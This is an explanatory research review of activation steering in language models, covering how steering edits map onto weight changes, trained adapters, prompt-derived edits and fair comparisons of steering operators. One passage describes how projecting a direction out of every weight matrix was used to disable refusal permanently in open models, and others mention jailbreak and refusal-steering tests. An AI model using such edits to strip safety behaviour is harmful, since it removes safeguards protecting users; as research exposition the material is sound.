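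## When is an activation edit the same as a change to the weights or the prompt?

Depending on the operation, developers can build an activation edit into a model's weights instead of applying it while the model runs.

An MLP ends with a matrix W. It takes a vector x, which lists how active the MLP's hidden units are, and produces the output Wx + b, where b is a fixed bias. The layer adds this output to the residual stream. Attention parts end with a similar matrix. Addition is the easiest operator to build in:

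(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

Adding a steering vector after a layer is the same as changing that layer's output bias. With v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the first entry of the bias rises by 2. Llama models have no such bias, so a developer would have to add one. A bias acts on every token, so it can't reproduce an edit that changes only the last token of the prompt.

Projecting v out of one part's output is also simple. If v has length one, the projection multiplies the output by the matrix I − vvᵀ, and a developer can multiply the weights by it in advance:

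W' = (I − vvᵀ)W

Suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). With v = (1, 0), W' has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). W maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3), while W' maps it to (0, 3).

Altering the part's weights differs from projecting the stream itself. If the stream is A = (3, 4) before the part adds its output, the original model produces (6, 7). Projecting the stream afterwards gives (0, 7), but the altered weights give (3, 7), because they don't change what was already in the stream. To keep v out of the stream entirely, a developer must alter every matrix that writes to it, including the table of initial token vectors, and treat any output biases the same way. Every term in the running sum then has zero component along v, so the total does too. Arditi and colleagues used this method in 2024 to disable refusal permanently in open models. Unlike a projection at one layer, this edit also stops later layers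 from adding v back, though they may still represent the concept along other directions.

A push along a vector d can also vary in strength with the input. If the strength is w·x for some fixed vector w, then

Wx + (w·x)d = (W + dwᵀ)x

The matrix dwᵀ has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of d. Projecting one part's output is the special case where d = −v and w = Wᵀv. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a sum of several such matrices, so an adapter of rank 8 pushes along eight directions, each with its own w.

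### Edits with a bend or a jump

Changing W alone can't reproduce one-sided removal or capping. If a matrix maps h to some vector, it maps −h to the negative of that vector, but one-sided removal turns a component of 3 into 0 and leaves a component of −3 unchanged.

Both are still small additions to a network. A hidden unit of the ReLU type applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs and writes that multiple of a fixed vector. One such unit is enough for either operator:

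| Edit, with v of length one | Equivalent change |
|---|---|
| Addition | Add αv to the output bias |
| Projection of one part's output | Replace W with (I − vvᵀ)W |
| Push along d with strength w·x | Add dwᵀ to W |
| One-sided removal | Add a unit that computes ReLU(h·v) and writes along −v |
| Floor at τ | Add a unit that computes ReLU(τ − h·v) and writes along v |
| Ceiling at τ | Add a unit that computes ReLU(h·v − τ) and writes along −v |
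| Sign operator | Add a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 at h·v = 0 and writes 2αv, and a constant −αv |

For B = (−1, 4) and a floor at 1, the unit computes ReLU(2) = 2 and moves B to (1, 4). For A, it computes ReLU(−2) = 0 and changes nothing.

The sign operator needs a step because sums of ReLU units never jump. Two ReLU units can come close:

sign(s) ≈ [ReLU(s + ε) − ReLU(s − ε)]/ε − 1

This is exact unless s is between −ε and ε, where the value rises steeply from −1 to 1. Rotation to a set cosine is harder to build in because it divides by the norm of part of the activation, which no finite number of ReLU units can do exactly.

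The added unit must take the raw stream as input, but an existing MLP receives a normalised copy, and most current models use smooth hidden units instead of ReLU. A developer would therefore have to place the unit beside the MLP, which changes the architecture as well as the weights.

### Training weights to imitate an edit

Contrast vectors have no exact equivalent of this kind, because they require two extra runs of the model for every input. In 2023, Zou and colleagues trained adapters to approximate them instead, a method they called low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA. For each training text, they took the unedited model's activations, added a contrast vector, and used the result as a target. They then trained the adapter so that the model's own activations came close to the target:

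loss = ‖h with adapter − (h without adapter + αv)‖

The loss covers the response tokens at several layers. After training, the developer can merge the adapter into the weights, and the model needs no extra runs.

The contrast vector v differs between texts, so the adapter has to learn how its change to the activations should vary. A trainable bias could not do this, because it adds the same vector for every text. Under a squared penalty, the best single vector is the average of the contrast vectors, so training a bias would recover a mean difference.

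LoRRA improved TruthfulQA scores, though by less than the contrast vectors it imitates. Zou and colleagues also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that records a player's points, power-seeking and immoral acts. In Llama 2 chat models, adapters trained against power-seeking and immoral acts modestly reduced both, with little change in points. This was early evidence that training weights to match edited activations can influence a long series of decisions, not only single answers.

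### Where in a layer to edit

LoRRA trains weights to imitate an activation edit. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the reverse problem of where an activation edit should act to imitate fine-tuning, the further training of a model's weights. It compares edits made before the MLP, just after the MLP, and after the whole layer, once its outputs have joined the stream.

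Write the MLP's output as Wm, where m lists the values of its hidden units. Fine-tuning changes both W and the weights that produce m. For small changes, the output therefore changes by

(ΔW)m + W(Δm)

Editing the MLP's input can change m, but it can't supply the first term, since W stays the same. An edit after the MLP can supply both terms, but it can't alter what the attention part adds or what the stream already contained. In a Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output had only 40 to 70 percent of the magnitude of the whole layer's output. An edit after the whole layer acts on all of that output.

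The match with fine-tuning is only approximate. For example, a layer that takes a single number x and outputs x + ReLU(x) maps 1 to 2 and −1 to −1.

| Change | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 |
| Fine-tuning that doubles F(x) | 3 | −1 |
| Steering that doubles the layer's output | 4 | −2 |
| Both, with F(x) halved before the output doubles | 3 | −2 |

Only the combination can produce 3 and −2, because rescaling F(x) alone never changes the second output, and rescaling the total alone keeps the two outputs in the same ratio.

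Adila and colleagues then trained an edit after every layer, h' = h + W₂W₁h, where the product W₂W₁ has rank 8. The table shows the difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and long inputs. The last column shows results for ordinary addition, with one trained vector per layer.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Edit after each layer | One vector per layer |
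|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | 0.41–0.45% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

With 0.04 percent of the parameters, the method came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. The paper also says the method consistently outperforms LoRA, but LoRA did better on Qwen.

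These results are weaker evidence about the best place to edit than they appear. ReFT also edits the residual stream, and Adila and colleagues applied it at every layer with the same number of trained parameters. Its much lower scores must therefore have another cause, perhaps the constraints on its matrices.

A comparison with LoFiT, which trains vectors for selected attention heads, tests the effect of the edit's location more directly. With equal numbers of parameters, vectors after each layer did better than LoFiT on two Llama models but slightly worse on Gemma and Qwen. On the larger, 8-billion-parameter Llama, LoFiT's average was 9.2 points below full fine-tuning. But most of the gap came from one benchmark with two answer options, on which LoFiT scored 48.7 percent, about the same as guessing.

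There are theoretical reasons to treat editing the whole stream as a sensible default, and the experiments are consistent with them. The experiments also suggest that making the operator nonlinear matters little when the directions are learned, because putting a nonlinear function between W₁ and W₂ hardly changed accuracy in models with at least 1.7 billion parameters.

Combining weight changes with steering has so far helped less than the theory might suggest. When Adila and colleagues trained both together and forced them to use different directions, the combination beat the best single method in three of nine comparisons, by at most 0.6 points, tied in two and lost in four.

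Plain addition can do better than it did in this table. Sinii and colleagues report that adding trained vectors at all layers can match full fine-tuning. Their study used reinforcement learning for mathematics, where fine-tuning may mostly bring out skills the model already has.

Weight changes may still work better than activation edits outside the training data. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* fine-tunes copies of a model on answers that show a trait and on answers that show its opposite, then uses the difference between their weights as the steering vector. It finds that this method often generalises further than activation steering.

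### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model

A dispute in November 2026 concerned the equivalence between weight changes and steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve another model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016 percent of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The paper presented this as a language model "natively" editing weights by reasoning about them.

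Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to get stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, 93 percent of its answers hit the 32,768-token limit without reaching a result. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. Astra then used the usual mean-difference recipe, looping minus productive, to get a looping direction u of length one.

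Astra then edited the output matrix W of the MLP in layers 15 and 19. Each column of W is the vector that one hidden unit writes to the stream. Write cⱼ for column j. The edit is

cⱼ' = cⱼ − α(u·cⱼ)u

Applying it to every column with α = 1 gives W' = (I − uuᵀ)W, the built-in projection. With α = 6, a column that used to write 1 unit along u writes −5 instead. Astra tried several versions on small batches of mathematics problems:

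| Columns edited in each layer | None | All | All | All | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Accuracy | about 9% | 33% | 43% | 48% | 55% |

Removing the looping direction helped, and pushing in the opposite direction helped more. An edit along a random direction reached only 12.5 percent. The final version used α = 6 on the 64 columns per layer that wrote most strongly along u in looping text. When Gaintseva and colleagues used a similar coefficient, 5, on whole activations, a Llama 2 model's writing got much worse. Astra's edit may have been able to use a large coefficient safely because it left over 98 percent of the columns in each matrix unchanged.

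To see why this is steering, add up the changes to the columns, each multiplied by the activity xⱼ of its hidden unit. The total is

(w·x)u

where wⱼ is −6(u·cⱼ) for an edited column and 0 for the rest. Suppose u = (1, 0), and W has just two columns, (2, 1) and (0.5, 3). Editing the first with α = 6 gives w = (−12, 0). When both hidden units have an activity of 1, the edit adds −12u, and the output changes from (2.5, 4) to (−9.5, 4). When only the second unit is active, w·x is 0 and the output stays at (0.5, 3).

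*A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the edit as a special case of input-dependent activation steering, in which the direction is fixed and the strength depends linearly on the current activations. AlphaSteer's edit has the same form, except that its w takes the residual stream as input instead of the MLP's hidden units.

Wang and colleagues call w the sensing vector because it determines how strongly the edit pushes. In Astra's edit, the formula fixes w once Astra has chosen the columns and α. Wang and colleagues made the edit more effective by training w instead and keeping u the same. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers.

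Barry chose w without training or trial and error. He labelled tokens from Qwen's own answers as looping or productive, then looked for a w that pushed strongly on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones. The push w·x is linear in w, so this is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. He also tried a direction calculated from Qwen's own answers instead of Astra's texts. All the scores in this table come from his tests:

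| | No edit | Astra's edit | Linear program, Astra's direction | Linear program, direction from Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 0 | 130,188 | 16,291 | 16,271 |
| GSM8K | 14.1% | 68.2% | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| MATH-500 | 7.0% | 50.9% | 51.7% | 47.8% |
| IFEval | 22.9% | 61.9% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

The linear program did about as well as Astra but changed only an eighth as many weights. It took minutes, while Astra's search for columns and coefficients took about eight hours. Astra's direction beat the one from Qwen's answers by about 4 points on both mathematics tests. That agrees with the finding about synthetic texts, though the advantage here is modest.

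The large gains may have come from stopping Qwen's looping rather than from teaching it mathematics. Qwen's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, nearly tripled too, as one would expect if looping had been preventing the model from finishing all kinds of answers. Astra could not meaningfully improve mathematics on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

Since the push and the rank-one weight change compute the same thing, examining the edited model can't show which description is right. The disagreement is about how Astra found the edit. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra worked on Qwen by writing Python programs, whereas in some other experiments it read raw weights. Wang and colleagues add that Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem. Astra still had to devise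 the texts, choose the layers and test the edit, as a researcher using activation steering would.

### A prompt as an edit to every token

Prompts also change behaviour by changing activations. An instruction such as "be polite" affects the answer because attention carries information from the instruction to later tokens.

For some time, prompts were better than steering vectors at making models write about a given concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for this task, found that prompting beat every steering method it tested, and that sparse autoencoders did especially badly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the second finding. When they used labelled examples to select the features, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA on the same benchmark, so the low scores partly reflected which features the benchmark had used.

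Prompting no longer outperforms steering on every model. The steering vectors that Bao and colleagues trained in 2026 scored higher on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-32B, though not on Gemma 2 9B.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure how a steering instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations. They let the model answer with the instruction in its prompt, then run the same answer through the model again without the instruction. Subtracting the second run's activations from the first's at a given layer yields one vector for each token of the answer. Adding those vectors at that layer in the run without the instruction reproduces the prompt's effect on the answer's activations there. When the instruction is in the prompt, later layers can also draw on it through attention, so an edit at one layer may miss part of its effect.

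Adding a fixed vector would be a perfect substitute at that layer if all these differences had the same direction and length, but their lengths vary widely. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the instruction strongly changed the activations of some tokens and barely changed others. They saw the same pattern with other traits and models.

A prompt's effect on one token can also be written as a weight change. Suppose an instruction changes the input of a matrix W from x to x + δ. Then

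W(x + δ) = (W + Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²)x

because xᵀx/‖x‖² equals 1. The added matrix has rank one, but it depends on x and δ, so each token needs its own. Let W leave every input unchanged, with x = (2, 0) and δ = (0, 1). The weight change then turns (2, 0) into (2, 1), as the prompt does. It also turns (4, 0) into (4, 2), even if the prompt would have produced (4, 1). Fixed weights can therefore imitate a prompt only as far as its effect on each token follows from that token's activation in a regular way.

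Heyman and Vandeputte's method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), relies on such a regularity. It keeps a single direction v for each layer and calculates the strength of the push from the activation:

h' = h + α ReLU(w·h + b)v

This is one added ReLU unit, like one-sided removal or a floor, but it uses one vector, w, to set the strength of the push and another, v, to make the push. With w = (0.5, 0), b = −0.5, v = (1, 0) and α = 2, the ReLU outputs 1 for A and 0 for B, so A moves to (5, 4) and B stays at (−1, 4). Addition with the same coefficient would move both.

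To train w, b and v, the researchers generate answers with the steering instruction and can discard those that are incoherent or don't show the trait. They then minimise the squared difference between the activations PSR produces and those the prompt produced. If they filter the answers, PSR is trained only on those where the prompt worked, so it can in principle do better than prompting does on average. LoRRA also matches target activations, but its targets come from added vectors.

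Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that edits which bring every token to the same component or cosine are not faithful to prompting, because prompts show a different pattern. That alone doesn't make these edits worse at steering, since a prompt is not necessarily the best way to change a model's behaviour.

Across three benchmarks and several models, PSR outperformed existing steering methods, especially among answers that stayed coherent. It also compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and on a test of persona steering. For traits where a single direction described the prompt's effect poorly, though, training PSR to make the prompted answers more probable could work better than training it to match the prompt's activations.

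## Does the operator matter more than the vector?

A TruthfulQA experiment by Zou and colleagues shows how much the vector can matter while the operator stays the same. They steered two Llama 2 chat models towards truthful answers and measured accuracy with the standard scoring method:

| Edit | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of ActAdd | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
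| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| LoRRA (trained weights) | 42.3% | 47.5% |

All three vector edits use addition. The paper's appendix specifies addition for the contrast vector, and ActAdd adds its vector by design. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers steer honesty by adding or subtracting reading vectors.

Replacing the ActAdd vector with a contrast vector, while keeping the same operator, raised the gain about sixfold, from 2.7 to 16.9 points in the smaller model and from 2.9 to 18.1 in the larger one. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The contrast vectors' lead is too large to be due to chance, but the 0.4-point difference between ActAdd and the reading vector in the 7B model could easily be.

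The edits may also differ in strength, because the paper gives a coefficient and layers only for the contrast vector. The contrast vector uses more information, since it comes from extra runs of the model on each question, which more than triple the computation. Telling the model in the prompt to be truthful did not raise the score, so the extra runs contributed something that the instruction alone did not.

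The vector edits in the table all use the same operator, so the table can't show how much the operator matters. Experiments that changed the operator and kept the vector have mostly found smaller differences. The sign operator beat addition by at most 6 points in the jailbreak test, and Aparin and Gaintseva's six operators differed most at strengths that badly damaged the model. Conditional steering is the big exception because CAST's switch prevented most of the needless refusals that constant addition caused, although it needed a second vector. So far, the vector seems to have more influence than the operator on how far a behaviour moves, while the operator seems to have more influence on which inputs the edit affects.

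### Five vectors, three tests

Zou and colleagues also compared five ways to compute a vector representing utility, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it. They used the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and pairs of short scenarios in which one was better than the other.

| Recipe | How it produces a vector |
|---|---|
| Prompt difference | Subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love" |
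| PCA | Finds the direction along which unlabelled scenarios vary most |
| K-means | Sorts unlabelled scenarios into two clusters and subtracts their centres |
| Mean difference | Subtracts the mean for bad scenarios from the mean for good ones |
| Logistic regression | Trains a linear classifier on labelled scenarios and uses its weights |

They tested each vector in three ways. First, they used it to classify new scenarios. For the addition test, they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one twice, adding the vector once with a positive coefficient and once with a negative one. They used a separate sentiment classifier to check whether the positive version was more cheerful. For the projection test, they removed the direction and measured how much the accuracy fell.

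The logistic-regression vector classified best, but adding or subtracting it barely changed the text. The prompt-difference vector classified and steered well, but projecting it out caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The PCA and K-means vectors had clear effects in all three tests, and the mean-difference vector did best overall.

The addition test may have made the prompt difference look better than it is. A vector made from "Love" and "Hate" could make any text sound more positive without changing the model's estimate of how good a situation is, and the sentiment classifier would score that as a success.

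### Why a direction can pass one test and fail another

Here h is the activation, u is a vector of length one, and J is the Jacobian of the model's logits with respect to h. Adding αu to h changes the logits by about αJu, and projecting u out of h changes them by about −(h·u)Ju. Classification uses h·u and does not involve J.

| Test | What the result depends on |
|---|---|
| Classification | How well h·u separates the two groups |
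| Addition | Ju, the direction's influence on the output |
| Projection | Both h·u and Ju, and what the remaining directions still encode |

The four prompts from the worked example show how the best classifier can be a poor steering vector. Their mean difference points along (1, 0). Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates two groups, gives (5, 3) instead:

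| Prompt | Component along (1, 0) | Component along (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, (4, 1) | 4 | 3.9 |
| Honest, (2, 5) | 2 | 4.3 |
| Dishonest, (1, 2) | 1 | 1.9 |
| Dishonest, (−1, 4) | −1 | 1.2 |

The gap between the lowest honest prompt and the highest dishonest one is 1 along the mean difference and 2 along (5, 3). Each activation's second number has the same average in both groups, so it can't distinguish honest from dishonest prompts by itself. But within each group, the first number is low when the second is high, and the classifier uses the second number to correct for this variation.

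Now suppose that only the first number affects whether the model answers honestly. Adding the mean difference can raise the first number by 3 without changing the second. Adding enough of (5, 3) to get the same rise also increases the second number by 1.8, which may disturb something else. Projecting out (5, 3) doesn't work well either, because it leaves the two groups' means 1.5 apart, half their original distance.

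The prompt-difference result has a different explanation, which is that a model can store the same concept along more than one direction. Suppose an activation is (3, 3) when the concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent, and the model acts on the concept whenever the two numbers add up to more than 2. Adding 3 along the first axis turns (0, 0) into (3, 0), which is enough to produce the behaviour. Projecting out the first axis turns (3, 3) into (0, 3), which is also enough, so removing that direction doesn't stop the behaviour.

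### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

The utility experiment compared separate recipes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, by Sadeghi and Becker, examines a continuous range of directions between two of them. Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. The directions are

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length one

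When λ is small, w is close to the discriminant. As λ grows, w approaches the mean difference. The researchers measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per entry of the activation. For the four prompts, τ is 3.5, and the formula gives:

| λ | Direction | Angle to the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.86, 0.51) | 31° |
| τ | (0.94, 0.33) | 19° |
| 10τ | (1.00, 0.07) | 4° |
| Infinite | (1, 0) | 0° |

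Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 such directions for truthfulness and for the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and edited each model at one layer, a little before the middle. To steer, they added each direction with a length proportional to the activation's norm.

To compare all directions at the same KL on neutral text, they ran each one at six strengths and interpolated to estimate its steering effect at the chosen KL. They interpolated along the square root of KL, since KL grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small. For example, if the effect is 0.2 at a KL of 0.0004 and 0.4 at 0.0016, the estimate at 0.0009 is 0.3, because the square root of 0.0009 is 0.03, halfway between the other two square roots, 0.02 and 0.04.

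In all six combinations of model and concept, directions near λ = τ classified best. With these directions, a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. The directions that steered best were much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. When the researchers repeated the test at ten layers, the same ordering appeared in 59 of 60 cases.

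For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect. Much of this shortfall arises because the directions that classified best pointed only partly along the mean difference, with cosines of 0.25 to 0.46. Because they disturbed neutral text less, the fixed KL allowed a stronger push, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. If only movement along the mean difference matters, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong should have 0.3 × 1.4 = 42 percent of the effect. Predictions made this way closely matched the measured truthfulness curves for Llama and Qwen but were too low for Gemma.

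### The same test with a rotation

Sadeghi and Becker then replaced addition with a norm-preserving rotation towards w. A gate makes the rotation larger the more an activation points away from w, and leaves the activation unchanged if it already points sufficiently towards w. They matched the KL on neutral text to the value used for addition.

The rotation could reach that KL in four of the six combinations, and in all four the best steering directions again lay closer to the mean difference than the best classifying directions did. In the other two, sentiment in Llama and in Qwen, the gate stayed mostly closed and even the largest rotation changed too little to reach that KL.

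The exact position of the best steering direction was less stable. The next table gives the steering effect of the best direction in the range, divided by that of the mean difference. The researchers chose the best direction on one set of examples and measured its effect on another. "Matched texts" means they built the vectors from the same kind of text they later steered.

| Concept | Model | Addition | Addition, matched texts | Rotation |
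|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.73 |
| | Qwen | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| | Gemma | 1.07 | 1.87 | 1.17 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 1.31 | 1.03 | – |
| | Qwen | 1.56 | 1.31 | – |
| | Gemma | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.62 |

The mean difference was nearly the best vector for truthfulness with addition, but with rotation an intermediate direction beat it by 73 percent in Llama and 40 percent in Qwen. These results suggest that the best vector depends on the operator, though Sadeghi and Becker warn against interpreting the ratios on their own.

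The gate skewed this comparison. The researchers set the strength on neutral sentences, where the gate was mostly closed for the intermediate direction (10τ). For truthfulness in Llama, the gate's average opening for that direction was 0.21 on neutral sentences and 0.43 on the task, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for the mean difference. The intermediate direction therefore got a much larger push on the task than the matching was meant to allow. The researchers did not test a rotation without a gate, which could have separated the effect of the rotation from that of the gate.

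The results also depended on whether the vectors came from the same kind of text as the steered prompts. In the main experiment, the sentiment vectors came from up to 120 words of each review, while the steered prompts contained only 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. When the texts matched, the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. Gemma's ratio of 1.87 arose mainly because the mean difference steered much less well with the new prompt. Classification and steering therefore favour different directions under both operators, but a vector fine-tuned for one operator and one kind of text may not be the best choice for others.

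### Why one vector works on some prompts and fails on others

A steering vector's effect can vary widely between prompts, and the average doesn't show this. A vector that raises the score by 1 on three-quarters of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of +0.5. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier studies found steering unreliable or even counterproductive for many behaviours.

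In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked at the activations that produce the steering vector to find out why some behaviours respond well to steering and others don't. Braun tested contrastive activation addition on a Llama 2 chat model, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The operator was always addition, so it can't explain this difference.

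One predictor of reliable steering was how well the individual pairs of examples agree with the vector they produce. Two sets of pairs can have the same mean difference and very different agreement:

| Differences within pairs | Mean difference | Cosine of each pair with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) and (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| (3, −6) and (3, 6) | (3, 0) | 0.45 |

Addition makes the same edit in both cases. In the second set, however, making a particular prompt honest requires a change mostly along the second axis, in opposite directions for the two pairs. Adding (3, 0) supplies only the small part that the two changes share. Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples were better separated along the vector. A developer can calculate both quantities before steering any text.

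Braun then built vectors for each behaviour with seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well overall, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be easy with the others. The behaviour therefore seems to matter more than how the vector is built. Braun concludes that one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that a model doesn't represent along a line. If so, adding any fixed vector would have this limit, however it was built. The correlations fit that explanation, but inconsistent or badly written examples could also lower the agreement between pairs.

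Even when a vector steers reliably, it may affect what a model reports about itself more than what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of making vectors on four open models. They applied each vector at the same strength while a model answered questionnaires about its attitude to risk and while it performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed the actions. A vector that makes a model's questionnaire answers more cautious may therefore leave its decisions almost unchanged.

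### Can behaviour identify a single vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that a model's outputs can't uniquely identify a steering vector. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation, then adding v and adding v + v₀ have the same effect on the logits, at least for small edits. For example, if the output depends only on the first number of an activation, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5), although the two vectors point 79 degrees apart.

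The two vectors are equivalent only under addition. Projecting (1, 0) out of A = (3, 4) lowers the first number from 3 to 0. Projecting out (1, 5) gives (2.12, −0.42), so the first number falls by less than a third. Testing a vector with several operators, as in the utility experiment, can therefore rule out candidates that are equivalent under addition.

The argument depends on directions that J maps exactly to zero, and a real model may have none. J has one row for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens and one column for each of about 4,000 entries in the activation, so every direction could have some influence. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many directions to have very little influence, which would make different vectors nearly equivalent. But J changes from one activation to the next, so a direction with no influence in one sentence may have some in another.

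In their second argument, they multiply all activations by an invertible matrix and adjust the next layer's weights to cancel it. The new network produces the same outputs as the old one, but its steering vector has different entries. They acknowledge that this changes the weights, so it doesn't provide two equivalent vectors for one fixed model.

One experiment added random components at right angles to vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each vector came from 50 pairs of prompts. Automatic scores, based on marker words and features such as sentence length, differed between the original and altered vectors by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama.

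This is weak evidence for the theory. The researchers chose the random component so that the altered vector was about as long as the original. Adding a component at right angles always lengthens a vector, so the component must have been small unless they also rescaled the result. A component one fifth as long as v, for example, lengthens the vector by 2 percent and turns it by 11 degrees. Two vectors that similar should steer the model in much the same way under almost any theory.

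More seriously, the random components alone scored 95 to 100 percent as well as v. This contradicts the theory, which predicts that a direction that J maps to zero should do nothing by itself. More likely, the scores depended mainly on the prompts and very little on steering.

Random directions do much worse in a stricter test. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards admitting that they didn't know the answers to trivia questions. They looked at wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, and measured how many more of them became admissions of ignorance. Both edits in this table cause the same KL on neutral text:

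| Direction added | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +44 points | +30 points | +18 points |
| Random | +7 points | +9 points | +1 point |

So the direction matters a great deal, even though many different directions may work. Braun's seven kinds of prompt are better evidence that several directions can work than the random components are, because each kind produced a vector by a reasonable method and the vectors pointed in different directions.

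### The form of an edit and the estimate of its vector

The title of Hewitt's companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, contains a useful distinction. Adding a fixed vector is a form, and the mean difference, PCA and gradient descent are ways of estimating that vector. In the November note on linear representations, Hewitt cites the companion note among the evidence for preferring trained vectors to mean differences. Hewitt adds that trained vectors avoid effects resembling crosstalk, in which steering for one thing changes another.

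If so, a poor result with a mean-difference vector may come from a poor estimate of the vector rather than from addition itself. For example, addition overtook prompting on some models once researchers had trained better vectors.

Bao and colleagues similarly treat RePS's training objective and the form of its edit as separate design choices, but the two can interact. RePS trains a vector to work with addition and one-sided removal but not with rotation or capping, so using that vector to compare all four operations would favor the first two.

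### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

An experiment can isolate the effect of the operator only if it keeps the vector, layer and edited tokens the same, which comparisons between named methods usually don't do. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, ActAdd adds its vector at a single token position, while inference-time intervention, another early method, shifts the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the full residual stream. Both use addition, so a difference in their scores can't be due to the operator.

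A developer may want to know which pair of operator and vector works best. Testing every operator with the same vector can't show this if one operator works best with the mean difference and another with a trained vector. Comparing pairs requires finding a good vector for each operator with the same data and the same amount of tuning, as Meek and colleagues partly did when they trained a separate vector for each one. But because both the operator and the vector change between pairs, the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the operator.

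The strength of the edit is harder to compare across operators, because a coefficient of 2, a floor at 1 and a rotation of 20 degrees have no common unit. Researchers can instead adjust each operator until it has the same effect on the target behaviour and compare the side effects, or match the side effects and compare the effect on the behaviour.

Suppose operator X makes a model refuse 70 percent of harmful requests while lowering its mathematics test score by 2 points, and 90 percent while lowering it by 8 points. Operator Y reaches 80 percent and lowers the score by 6 points. Interpolating between the two settings of X gives a loss of about 5 points at 80 percent, so X is slightly better than Y at equal effect, if the difference is larger than the sampling error. Testing X at a setting that actually reaches 80 percent would be more reliable, since side effects rarely grow linearly.

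Matching operators by their side effects on neutral text works for those that edit every activation, but can fail for those that act only under some condition. A floor that no neutral sentence triggers causes no KL divergence on neutral text, however strongly it changes activations on other text. The gated rotation had a milder version of this problem. For conditional operators, researchers should match the effect on the target behaviour and measure side effects on several kinds of text, including harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

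Finally, they should run every operator on the same prompts and report the change for each prompt as well as the average. Two operators could both raise refusals from 60 to 80 percent, one by changing 20 of every 100 answers from compliance to refusal, and the other by changing 30 from compliance to refusal and 10 from refusal to compliance. The average would not show that the second operator made the model comply with 10 harmful requests it used to refuse.
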